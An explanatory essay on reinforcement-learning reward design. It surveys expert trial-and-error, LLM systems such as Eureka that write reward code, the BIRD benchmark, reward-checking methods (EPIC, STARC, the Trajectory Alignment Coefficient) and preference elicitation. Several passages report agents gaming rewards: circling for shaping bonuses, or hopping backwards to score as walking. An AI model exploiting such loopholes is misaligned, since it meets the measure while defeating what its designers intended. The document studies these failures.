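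Another bird could plan far ahead but could see a worm only when it was on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, it caught fewer worms than a bird that moved at random. The best reward gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating, and with it the bird caught more than ten times as many worms as the random bird. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked did better still.

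A false reward can also help in the driving example. Suppose the designer judges the car by expected return, so fast driving is best. The car already has the average return for cautious driving, which is 3.1. It tries driving fast ten times and adopts it if the average is higher. One crash in ten trips leaves an average of 4, but two crashes lower it to −2, so the car adopts fast driving only about 74 per cent of the time. If the designer scores a crash at −10 instead of −50, fast driving still has the higher average after three crashes, and the car adopts it about 99 per cent of the time.

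The altered reward works for this way of learning and these roads, but it can fail on different roads. If one road in five is obstructed, the true expected return is −2 for fast driving and 2.2 for cautious driving. Under the altered reward, which scores a crash at −10, fast driving still appears to be worth 6, so the car drives fast.

### Trial and error

Singh and colleagues could test thousands of rewards because their grid was tiny, but most designers search by hand. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and start again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 89 per cent of those surveyed considered their own rewards suboptimal.

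A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm used to tune it. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it beats some alternative in the setting where the designer tested it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of settings. A setting here means an algorithm, its parameters and an environment.

To see how common this is, they trained ten agents in each setting with each of the 5,196 reward functions mentioned in the first section. They ranked the rewards by the agents' performance over all of training and compared the rankings from different settings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.04 and 0.12 for different discount factors and learning rates, so a reward's rank with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost no help in predicting its rank with 0.8.

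They also tried 107 rewards with four learning algorithms. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for PPO and A2C, which are closely related. The sparse performance measure itself was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. With one reward function, DDQN agents averaged 232,055 fed steps out of a possible million, while A2C agents averaged only 107. The gap was smaller but still large when they repeated the test with 30 more runs.

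The rankings may be more closely related than these figures suggest. Ten agents give a noisy estimate, and noise pushes tau towards zero. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a given reward, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in the task itself rather than in how easily an algorithm learns it. Even so, the result casts doubt on many comparisons between algorithms. If researchers tune a reward with one algorithm and another then does worse on it, the tuning may be the reason.

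### What 30 experts did in an hour

Booth and colleagues then watched people design rewards. They gave 30 participants from four American universities, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could in Hungry-Thirsty. Participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the sparse measure, yet 97 per cent of participants replaced it with a more elaborate reward function. On average, they tried about four each.

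Booth and colleagues tested the submitted rewards by computing the best policy under each one and checking whether it did as well on the performance measure as the best policy under the sparse reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 14 passed when food and water were as far apart as possible, so the other 16 (53 per cent) failed to encode the task.

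The study also found overfitting among 15 (68 per cent) of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. These 15 had each tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, DDQN reached 138,092 fed steps with the rejected reward and 1,031 with the submitted one. However, the comparison did not account for which algorithm each participant had used, so some of them may simply have chosen badly rather than fitted their reward too closely to one algorithm.

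### Scoring steps when the agent adds them up

The experts' most common mistake, made by 83 per cent of them, was to score each state by how good it seemed. One participant decided that being fed and not thirsty was best and gave it 1, while being hungry and thirsty was worst and got −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being fed but thirsty got −0.35.

This is a reasonable ranking of moments, but the agent maximises a sum, so how long it spends in each state matters as much as the state's score. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart. After drinking, the agent walks nine steps to the food, at 0.3 per step. If it arrives before becoming thirsty, it eats for about nine steps at 1 per step, then walks nine steps back, thirsty, at −1 per step. The total is about 2.7 over 27 steps, or 0.1 per step. More than half of its trips will go worse, because it will become thirsty on the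 way to the food. Standing at the water and drinking gives about 0.3 per step, or 0.17 if the agent is thirsty one step in ten, so it does best by never eating.

Scoring moments would be correct for an agent with a discount factor of 0, which maximises only the next reward. With any other discount factor, the designer has to compare total rewards over whole trajectories. This can be done without training an agent, as the next section explains. Only 30 per cent of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function failed when the food was far from the water.

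### How researchers designed rewards for driving

Researchers who publish work on driving design rewards in a similar way. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers in detail and wrote to the researchers. The eight teams that described how they had designed their rewards had all used trial and error. The teams started with a weighted sum of several quantities, such as speed and distance from the centre of the lane, and changed the weights or the quantities until the car drove acceptably.

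The papers themselves revealed little of this. Only one of the ten papers fully stated the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Eight rewarded a style of driving as well as results, a practice known as reward shaping, but none separated the two kinds of reward. Two acknowledged the shaping, and one of these discussed its drawbacks. In that paper, cars in a racing game failed to take the best line because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

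Only three of those eight papers reported their policies' returns. Most compared policies by other measures, such as the number of collisions. If a car crashes often and the paper doesn't report its return, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm learned badly or the reward function penalized crashes too lightly.

Trial and error catches some mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in these rewards, such as one that lets a car collect points for progress by circling forever, and they think designers would have noticed and fixed any. They accept trial and error in two cases, when a designer is tuning a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true reward, and when the true reward needs correcting because an agent's behaviour shows that it measures the wrong thing.

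Booth and colleagues likewise recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn. This seems the right lesson from the optimal reward problem. The designer can adjust the second reward freely and judge the results by the first, which stays fixed.

Designers can also calculate the second reward. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) has an expert compute rewards that speed up learning, are simple enough to interpret, and leave the best policy unchanged. The expert must already know the best policy, which most designers don't know. Devidze also develops a method in which the agent designs its own extra rewards as it learns.

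### Language models that write reward code

Since 2023, researchers have automated much of the trial and error with large language models. Ma and colleagues' system, Eureka, works on simulated robots and repeats the following steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function, and writes 16 candidate reward functions as computer programs.
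2. A standard algorithm trains a policy under each candidate that runs.
3. The system scores each policy with a fitness function supplied by the designer, and keeps the best candidate.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program and a summary of how each part of its reward, and the fitness, changed during training. It then writes 16 revised candidates.

Eureka does this for five rounds and repeats the search five times for each task. The summary in the last step matters because a single fitness score doesn't show which part of a reward failed. In one example, where a robot hand had to rotate an object, the model changed a constant in the reward for rotation, replaced the formula for the distance between fingertips and object, and added a term for how fast the object was spinning.

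Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka's did at least as well on 24 of 29 tasks. The learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka could try hundreds of candidates and select them by the same fitness function that decided the comparison. The result shows that a large automated search can beat an expert's reward on a given measure, but not that the model understands the task better than the expert.

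Later systems changed parts of this loop. CARD saves training time by first checking whether a new reward ranks stored successes above stored failures. RF-Agent organises its attempts as a tree, so it can return to an earlier idea. REvolve, which was designed for tasks such as driving where good behaviour is hard to quantify, has people choose between videos of different policies. RDA needs no fitness function during the search, because a model that can interpret images uses frames of the robot's behaviour to rate how well the robot completed the task.

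### Which parts of the loop matter?

Each system came with its own tasks and training methods, so it was hard to tell which ideas worked. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by a team from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such systems under the same conditions. The team compared Eureka, CARD, RF-Agent, REvolve, RDA and R*. The same language model wrote every reward function, and every system except CARD trained 40 policies per search. The 21 tasks came from four collections: simple movement (MuJoCo), robot arms (Meta-World), patient care (Assistax) and humanoid robots (HumanoidBench).

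REvolve, using the benchmark's own scores instead of human choices, did best on three collections and came second to RDA on the humanoid tasks. No other system was consistently better than the rest. CARD did worse, but by less than one might expect with only about a tenth of the training.

The team then switched 30 individual design choices on and off in nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, rather than the last version
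- giving the language model a summary of the results
- using success at the task as the fitness
- letting the language model see the previous four turns of its work.

The choices without a clear benefit included showing the model the simulator's source code and reporting on each part of the reward, both central to Eureka. This doesn't prove them useless, since nine tasks can't reveal small effects and a newer language model may need less help than GPT-4 did. With 30 choices tested, one of the four successes could also be due to chance.

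Simple choices combined well. The team started from RDA and tested 24 variations of it on four tasks. The final version and a closely related one that ranks candidates by the reward supplied with each task ranked in the top two overall. They remained the top two when the team excluded every task used in development.

Successive revisions did not bring the rewards closer to the ones supplied with the tasks. On the ten robot-arm tasks, the team measured how far each search's best reward was from the supplied one, using a metric that ignores some differences that can't affect the best policy. Over five rounds, this distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of system and task and rose in ten. Closeness to the supplied reward also didn't predict a better score. This fits Singh and colleagues' argument that the best reward for an agent to learn from need not resemble the standard by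 which the designer judges the agent.

### High scores for strange behaviour

Two members of the BIRD team also watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. For most tasks, they also rated whether it had done so in a natural way. The correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores varied widely:

| Collection | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Robot arms | 0.78 |
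| Simple movement | 0.57 |
| Care for patients | 0.36 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.26 |

The two low figures seem to have different causes. In the care tasks, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. A robot arm could reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the raters often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right place, which the benchmark measured. With only five tasks, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.76.

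In the humanoid tasks, the raters judged the policies to be worse than their benchmark scores suggested, and the scoring seems to be at fault. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the full score for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The team then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well as the nine. The two raters, both members of the team, are too few to represent what people in general want. But few people would call hopping while facing backwards walking, and 70 of the raters' 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks were the lowest possible.

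The supplied reward for the care tasks had faults too. One robot scored well for scratching a simulated patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

The problem remains when an automated judge replaces the score. The model's ratings of the robots' behaviour from images matched the benchmark about as well as people's ratings did on poor and middling policies. On the best policies, its average error almost doubled, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search that relies on this judge therefore gets less guidance as its policies improve.

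### What an experiment can justify

All these experiments take a performance measure F as given. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method wouldn't work where F itself is hard to specify. Testing more algorithms and environments makes a result more general, but doesn't give a reason to care about F.

Suppose a designer uses a system like Eureka to find a reward for the car in the driving example. If F is the expected return, the search will favour rewards that reliably teach the car to drive fast. If F is the average return over the worst half of trips, it will favour rewards that teach cautious driving. Both searches can succeed, but their success doesn't show which car a passenger should choose. To compare the two measures by experiment, the designer would need a third measure and would have to justify that one too.

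An experiment can still give a designer reason to reject a measure. Before training a humanoid robot, a designer may think that staying upright and moving at the right speed adequately defines walking. A robot that scores well by hopping backwards is a counterexample, and searching through many rewards is a good way to find such cases. A later section covers the theory of why optimisation exposes them. But someone has to look at the robot and judge that it isn't walking, because the score doesn't reveal the problem.

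## How can a reward function be checked against what was meant?

The most direct check is to train an agent on the reward function and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can mislead, because bad behaviour may be the fault of the learning algorithm rather than the reward, and the reward may be wrong even when the agent behaves well. Suppose a user prefers destination A, then B, then C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

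Reading a reward function takes less time than training an agent on it, but it can also mislead. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers but not how the function ranks policies. Changing the reward for reaching a goal from 0.001 to −0.001 is a tiny numerical change, yet it reverses the ranking.

### Why different rewards can rank policies alike

Many designers add reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that seems likely to lead to good results. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives a number to each situation, such as how close it is to the destination. If the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ by action a, its reward becomes

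r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does each later term except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches 0 as T grows, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. In a task that ends, the designer can get the same result by setting Φ to 0 in every terminal state. This change preserves the ranking of policies that start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping can otherwise reverse a ranking.

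A car that can loop between two junctions shows what happens without this precaution. It starts at junction A, one move from junction B. From B it can drive home, which earns 10 and ends the trip, or return to A. The discount factor is 0.9. One designer adds 3 points for every move towards home and nothing for moves away from it. Another uses a potential Φ of −3 for each move remaining to home, so Φ is −6 at A, −3 at B and 0 at home.

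| Policy | Original return | With the 3-point bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive home | 9 | 14.7 | 15 |
| Circle between A and B forever | 0 | 15.8 | 6 |

With the bonus, the best policy is never to arrive home, because the car earns 3 points each time it leaves A and loses nothing by going back. With the potential, moving from A to B adds 3.3 and going back to A subtracts 2.4. The total return from driving home and the total return from going back and forth both rise by exactly 6, so driving home stays 9 points ahead. A similar bonus caused this problem in a well-known experiment from 1998, where an agent that earned rewards for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles.

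Ng and colleagues also show that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, adding any reward that isn't potential-based may make an inferior policy score highest. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation of why potential-based rewards are harmless. An agent that receives them makes the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but takes its first estimates of each action's value from the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess, which experience can correct.

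A designer who does know the environment has more freedom. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of:

- potential-based shaping
- multiplication by a positive number
- a redistribution of reward among the possible results of an action that leaves the action's average reward unchanged.

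In the driving example, suppose a second function gave every fast drive the average return of 4, whether or not the car crashed. It would rank every policy the same way as the original, but anyone who read it would conclude that the designer had forgotten about crashes. The average returns under the two functions differ only if the share of obstructed roads changes. If one road in five is obstructed, fast driving is worth −2 on average under the original function and still 4 under the second.

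### How much risk does a reward function allow?

A designer can check a reward function by calculating the returns it gives to a few trajectories that people find easy to rank, then comparing the two rankings. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published driving reward functions that were detailed enough for this calculation, seven gave the crash the higher return. This can happen when the reward for completing half the trip outweighs the penalty for crashing.

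The reward in the driving example passes this test, since it ranks a successful trip (10) above parking (0) and parking above a crash (−50). The indifference check is more demanding. It asks what chance of a crash, q, would make driving exactly as good as staying parked:

10(1 − q) − 50q = 0, so q = 1/6

The function thus ranks driving above parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, a risk that few people would accept. To compare such thresholds with accident statistics, Knox and colleagues convert them into distances:

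kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Here p is the chance of success at the point of indifference, and the 0.5 is the half-trip before the crash. When p is 5/6, the car completes five trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km, the function allows a crash every 55 km.

Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions ranked driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the risk for sober drivers of that age by 37, but no plausible correction would close such a large gap. One of the nine reward functions came from a paper about a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

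The check also shows how large the penalty would have to be. If a successful trip is worth 10 and the designer accepts one crash in a million trips, a crash must score about −10 million. One objection is that an untrained agent would crash so often that it would correctly learn not to drive, and would stop moving permanently. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. This reply seems right, because a crash is equally serious whether or not the agent is trained.

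### Eight sanity checks

These two comparisons are among eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward function. Failing some of the checks proves that the function is faulty, while failing others is only a reason to look more closely.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a style of behaviour, with no guarantee that the best policy stays best | Fault |
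| Preference order | The reward ranks two trajectories against a clear human consensus | Fault |
| Indifference point | The reward allows more risk than people accept | Fault |
| Learnable loophole | Trained agents show unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages | Fault |
| Missing attribute | The reward omits a result that people care about | Warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same result | Warning |
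| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until training succeeded | Warning |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode or similar details | Warning |

To test for a loophole, the designer can take a trajectory with the unwanted behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compare the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

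Redundancy is harder to notice. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, but the designer can't just remove either one, because collisions also hurt people and repairs also cover ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into separate harms and counting repairs once. Shi and Knox's design method includes a similar step, where the designer selects a small set of measurable results to represent the rest before setting any weights.

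### Measuring the distance to a reference reward

The sanity checks reveal particular faults but don't measure how far a reward function is from the right one. If a trusted reward function already exists, a designer can measure that distance without training an agent. Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), has two stages.

The first stage removes potential-based shaping. EPIC replaces each reward with

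C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for situations and actions sampled at random. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s by 1. The reward for leaving s then falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The same happens for s′.

The second stage samples many steps and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

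Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for the wrong reward, its regret under the right one is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the right rewards, and K reflects how well the sampled steps cover those taken by the best policy for each reward function. The limit on regret shrinks to 0 as the distance does, but it is loose. With γ at 0.99 and both K and ‖R‖ at 1, a distance of 0.01 still gives a limit of 16.

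In experiments, EPIC distance predicted how well agents performed better than this limit suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned four reward functions for a maze by different methods and trained new agents on each. Two functions were close to the true reward, at distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and agents trained on them earned about −5.5, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. The other two were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents earned −27 and −31. The pattern held when the researchers moved the maze's wall.

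They also built a reward to defeat the method. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where its value was higher than at the goal. Random movement seldom reached that spot, so when steps were sampled that way, the distance was only 0.02, smaller than for either of the good rewards. Yet agents trained on it earned −30. When the researchers mixed random and expert movement, the distance rose to 0.40. EPIC can therefore miss a serious error if the sample contains few of the steps where it occurs. Sampling very widely creates a different problem, because it includes steps that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward's values are inaccurate outside the data that produced it.

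Skalse and colleagues raise a different objection. EPIC limits regret relative to the size of the rewards, but large rewards can cancel out and leave little difference between the best and worst policies. A regret that looks small beside the rewards may then be most of what was at stake. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two functions that rank all policies alike. Their own family of measures, STARC (standardised reward comparison), works in three steps:

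1. Replace each reward with a standard form that removes both shaping and redistribution. One way is to calculate how much better each action is, on average, than following some fixed policy.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, to remove differences of scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

In the driving example, with parking as the fixed policy, the standard form for parked, cautious and fast is (0, 3.1, 4). Dividing by its length, 5.06, gives (0, 0.61, 0.79). The function that gives 4 for every fast drive has the same standard form, so its distance from the original reward is 0. If a crash scores −60 instead of −50, the standard form is (0, 3.1, 3) and the distance is 0.14. The best policy is then cautious driving, which loses 0.9 of the 4 points available under the original reward. If a crash scores −90, the distance is 0.88. Fast driving then ties with parking,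 so an agent could switch from fast driving to parking and lose all 4 points.

The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 exactly when they rank all policies the same way. The worst-case regret, as a share of the gap in reward between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance, so a large distance means that some pair of policies will show a large regret. EPIC has no such lower bound. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC measure and 0.78 for EPIC.

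The distance between two reward functions cannot be calculated exactly in large environments, and estimates of it can be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0. The estimates still put the test functions in the expected order, so they can help in choosing between candidate reward functions.

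A STARC distance also applies to only one environment. A distance of 0 between the original driving reward and the flat reward of 4 is correct while one road in ten is obstructed, but dangerously wrong for a car that will move to worse roads. Skalse and colleagues answer that the designer can calculate the distance for the new environment. This works if the designer can sample from that environment beforehand.

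Both measures need a reference reward, and a designer who had one would often just use it. Gleave and colleagues accept that such a reference rarely exists outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by several methods and trusting the largest group that agree, but methods that learn from the same flawed data may all make the same mistake. The measures are most useful to researchers testing whether a reward-learning method can recover a reward they already know.

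### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

Muslimani and colleagues use a person's rankings as the reference instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes pairs of trajectories, or of gambles over trajectories, that a person has ranked, and ranks the same pairs by expected return. It is then

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

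Most people would rank four prospects from the driving example in this order, from best to worst: a successful trip, staying parked, fast driving with its one-in-ten chance of a crash, and a certain crash. The reward function ranks fast driving (4) above parking (0) but matches people's ranking on the other five pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If a crash scores −90, fast driving ties with parking and σ = 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. If it scores −100, all six pairs match and σ = 1.

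That perfect score should worry the designer, because the indifference check shows that a reward of −100 for a crash still allows a crash on one trip in eleven. The coefficient counts how many pairs the reward ranks correctly, so it misses any error that none of those pairs exposes. Adding a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of a crash would reveal this error.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps designers by asking 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, the grid of food and water. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and picked the function that fitted it better. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95 per cent when a plot of the rankings was added.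 The paper describes the improvement as 41 per cent, which is a relative increase, not percentage points. Participants also reported less mental effort.

The result is encouraging but narrow. The researchers chose some of the reward functions because those functions score moments instead of totals, a common mistake that a measure comparing whole trajectories is well suited to detect. They took the ranking from the task's performance measure, so they didn't test whether a real expert's judgements would be consistent enough to help. In this grid, 12 trajectories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200, but a city may need more because many more things can go wrong there.

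In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, using one researcher's preferences between pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent when the designer had not. The second group had only five people. Its average and standard error imply that one person's agents landed on the pad nearly every time and the other four people's almost never, so one more successful designer would have doubled the average. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

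The coefficient takes little compute, which may matter more in large searches. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used it to discard unpromising rewards for a racing game before training, because training one production-quality agent takes about ten days. A model that interprets video supplied the preferences, so a high coefficient meant agreement with the model's judgement, not necessarily a person's.

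### What each check needs and what it can miss

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training and watching | Computing time and someone to judge the behaviour | Errors in ranking behaviour that the trained agent doesn't show |
| Indifference check | Three outcomes and a view of acceptable risk | Errors about any other outcome |
| EPIC | A reference reward and a broad sample of steps | Errors on steps that the sample seldom includes |
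| STARC | A reference reward and access to the environment | Errors that matter only in another environment |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A person's rankings of trajectories | Errors on pairs that nobody ranked, and how serious each error is |

The indifference check seems the best place for most designers to start. It takes a few minutes and no training, and it would have exposed flaws in all nine driving rewards. The coefficient covers more kinds of behaviour if the designer includes rare and unpleasant cases among the trajectories and doesn't rely on whatever a trained agent happens to do.

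None of the calculations can reveal a case that nobody considered, such as the parked car that blocks an ambulance. A designer could correct the crash score until the indifference point was acceptable and the coefficient was 1, and the reward would still include no penalty for blocking the ambulance.

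## Can the objective be drawn from people instead of written by hand?

A designer who doesn't know how bad a crash is can ask the passengers. The oldest way of asking is the standard gamble, which comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction of a utility function. It reverses the previous section's indifference check, starting with the risk that a passenger would accept and working out the crash score. If a passenger is indifferent between staying parked and a drive that ends in a crash with probability p and otherwise scores 10, the crash score is

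c = −10(1 − p)/p

If p is 0.1, the crash scores −90. If p is 0.001, it scores −9,990.

Small errors in p change the score much more when p is small. If a passenger says 0.101 instead of 0.1, the crash score changes from −90 to −89. The same error at 0.001, saying 0.002 instead, changes the score from −9,990 to −4,990. Few people have any experience of telling a risk of 0.001 from a risk of 0.002.

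### How stable are the answers?

Medical researchers have used the standard gamble for decades. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a typical interview. The patient imagines a health condition and a pill that cures it with some probability but otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies the probability until the patient's answer changes.

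The results depend on how the interviewer asks. Chajewska and colleagues cite work by Fromberg and Kane from 1989 showing that different methods give very different results for the same person. They also cite a 1998 study by Lenert and colleagues, in which the final value depended on the order in which the interviewer tried the probabilities. People need training before they can answer such questions, and many still contradict themselves. Their answers also depend on the wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people chose the safer of two public health programmes when the question described lives saved, and the riskier one when it described the same results as deaths.

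### Asking only what affects the decision

As the section on regret showed, one answer about the crash score can settle how the car should drive. If a passenger would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-seven chance of a crash, their score for a crash is below −60, which is low enough to favour cautious driving.

Chajewska and colleagues turned this idea into a method. They treat a person's utilities as unknown quantities and estimate a probability distribution for them from other people's answers. Their program then repeats three steps:

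1. Find the best decision, using the average of the utilities that are still possible.
2. Stop if the expected loss from not knowing the true utilities is small enough.
3. Otherwise, ask the standard-gamble question whose answer would improve the decision most on average, and update the distribution.

Suppose the crash score is equally likely to be −20, −100 or −1,000. Fast driving then has a very poor expected return, so the car would drive cautiously for an expected return of 3.1. Now suppose the program first asks whether the passenger would accept a one-in-seven chance of a crash. There is a one-in-three chance that the passenger says yes, in which case the score must be −20 and the car can drive fast for an expected return of 7. If the passenger says no, the car still drives cautiously. Asking the question raises the expected return from 3.1 to 4.4. Asking about a one-in-50 chance would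 separate −100 from −1,000, a difference of 900 points, but it would not raise the expected return because the car would drive cautiously after either answer.

The researchers tested the method on decisions about prenatal testing, which depend on how a woman weighs the risk of miscarriage against the chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. The answers to the program's questions came from utilities that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study. Although the model had 108 possible outcomes, the program needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. Its recommendations fell short of the best ones by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.28 in the worst case. With a stricter stopping rule, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the worst loss fell to 0.087.

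Most of the questions were also far from the woman's point of indifference, and people answer such questions most reliably. But the simulated women never made a mistake, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with real people's answers.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, allows for mistaken answers by giving each kind of question a fixed chance of a wrong yes or a wrong no. He also assigns a penalty to each question and plans several questions ahead, because choosing one question at a time can fail. Suppose a new route is worth 1 point if the passenger likes hills and −4 otherwise, plus 1 point if the passenger doesn't mind tolls and −4 otherwise. The four combinations of preferences are equally likely, and the usual route is worth 0. If the program learns only that the passenger likes hills, the new route's expected value is still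 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the same holds for tolls. No single answer can change the decision, so a program that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. If it asked both questions, it would find that the new route is worth 2 points one time in four.

Averaging over possible utilities also requires a common scale, as Boutilier warns. Suppose the crash score is equally likely to be −20 or −100. Compared with cautious driving, fast driving gains 3.9 points in the first case and loses 4.1 in the second, so cautious driving is slightly better on average. If each possible utility function is rescaled so that a crash is 0 and a quick trip is 1, as the standard gamble usually does, the gain becomes 3.9/30 = 0.13 and the loss 4.1/110 = 0.04, so fast driving is better. Rescaling changes the decision even though the passenger's possible preferences stay the same. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with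 the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier choose standard-gamble questions that reduce the largest possible regret. Their method doesn't need probabilities for the possible utilities, but it still needs a common scale.

### Choosing a measure by comparing classifiers

Asking people to compare finished systems avoids questions about gambles. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. In the paper's example, a doctor wants a program to diagnose cancer. She knows that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, but can't say how much worse.

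They assume that she scores a classifier by

φ = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

TN (true negatives) is the share of all patients who are healthy and whom the classifier calls healthy. TP (true positives) is the share of all patients who have cancer and whom it flags. The weight a is unknown. If a patient has cancer with probability η, flagging that patient adds (1 − a)η to the expected score, and not flagging adds a(1 − η), so flagging is better whenever η is above a. Finding the doctor's weight therefore means finding the probability of cancer above which she would want the classifier to flag a patient.

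The score falls as the threshold moves away from the best one in either direction, so the program can search by halving the range. In each round, it takes five evenly spaced thresholds, asks the doctor to compare the results of each neighbouring pair, and keeps the half of the range around her favourite. Five rounds, or 20 comparisons, narrow the weight to a range of about 0.03. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can manage with substantially fewer comparisons as the required precision increases. They also prove that the error stays limited if the doctor makes mistakes only when comparing classifiers that she values almost equally. They tested the method with simulated answers.

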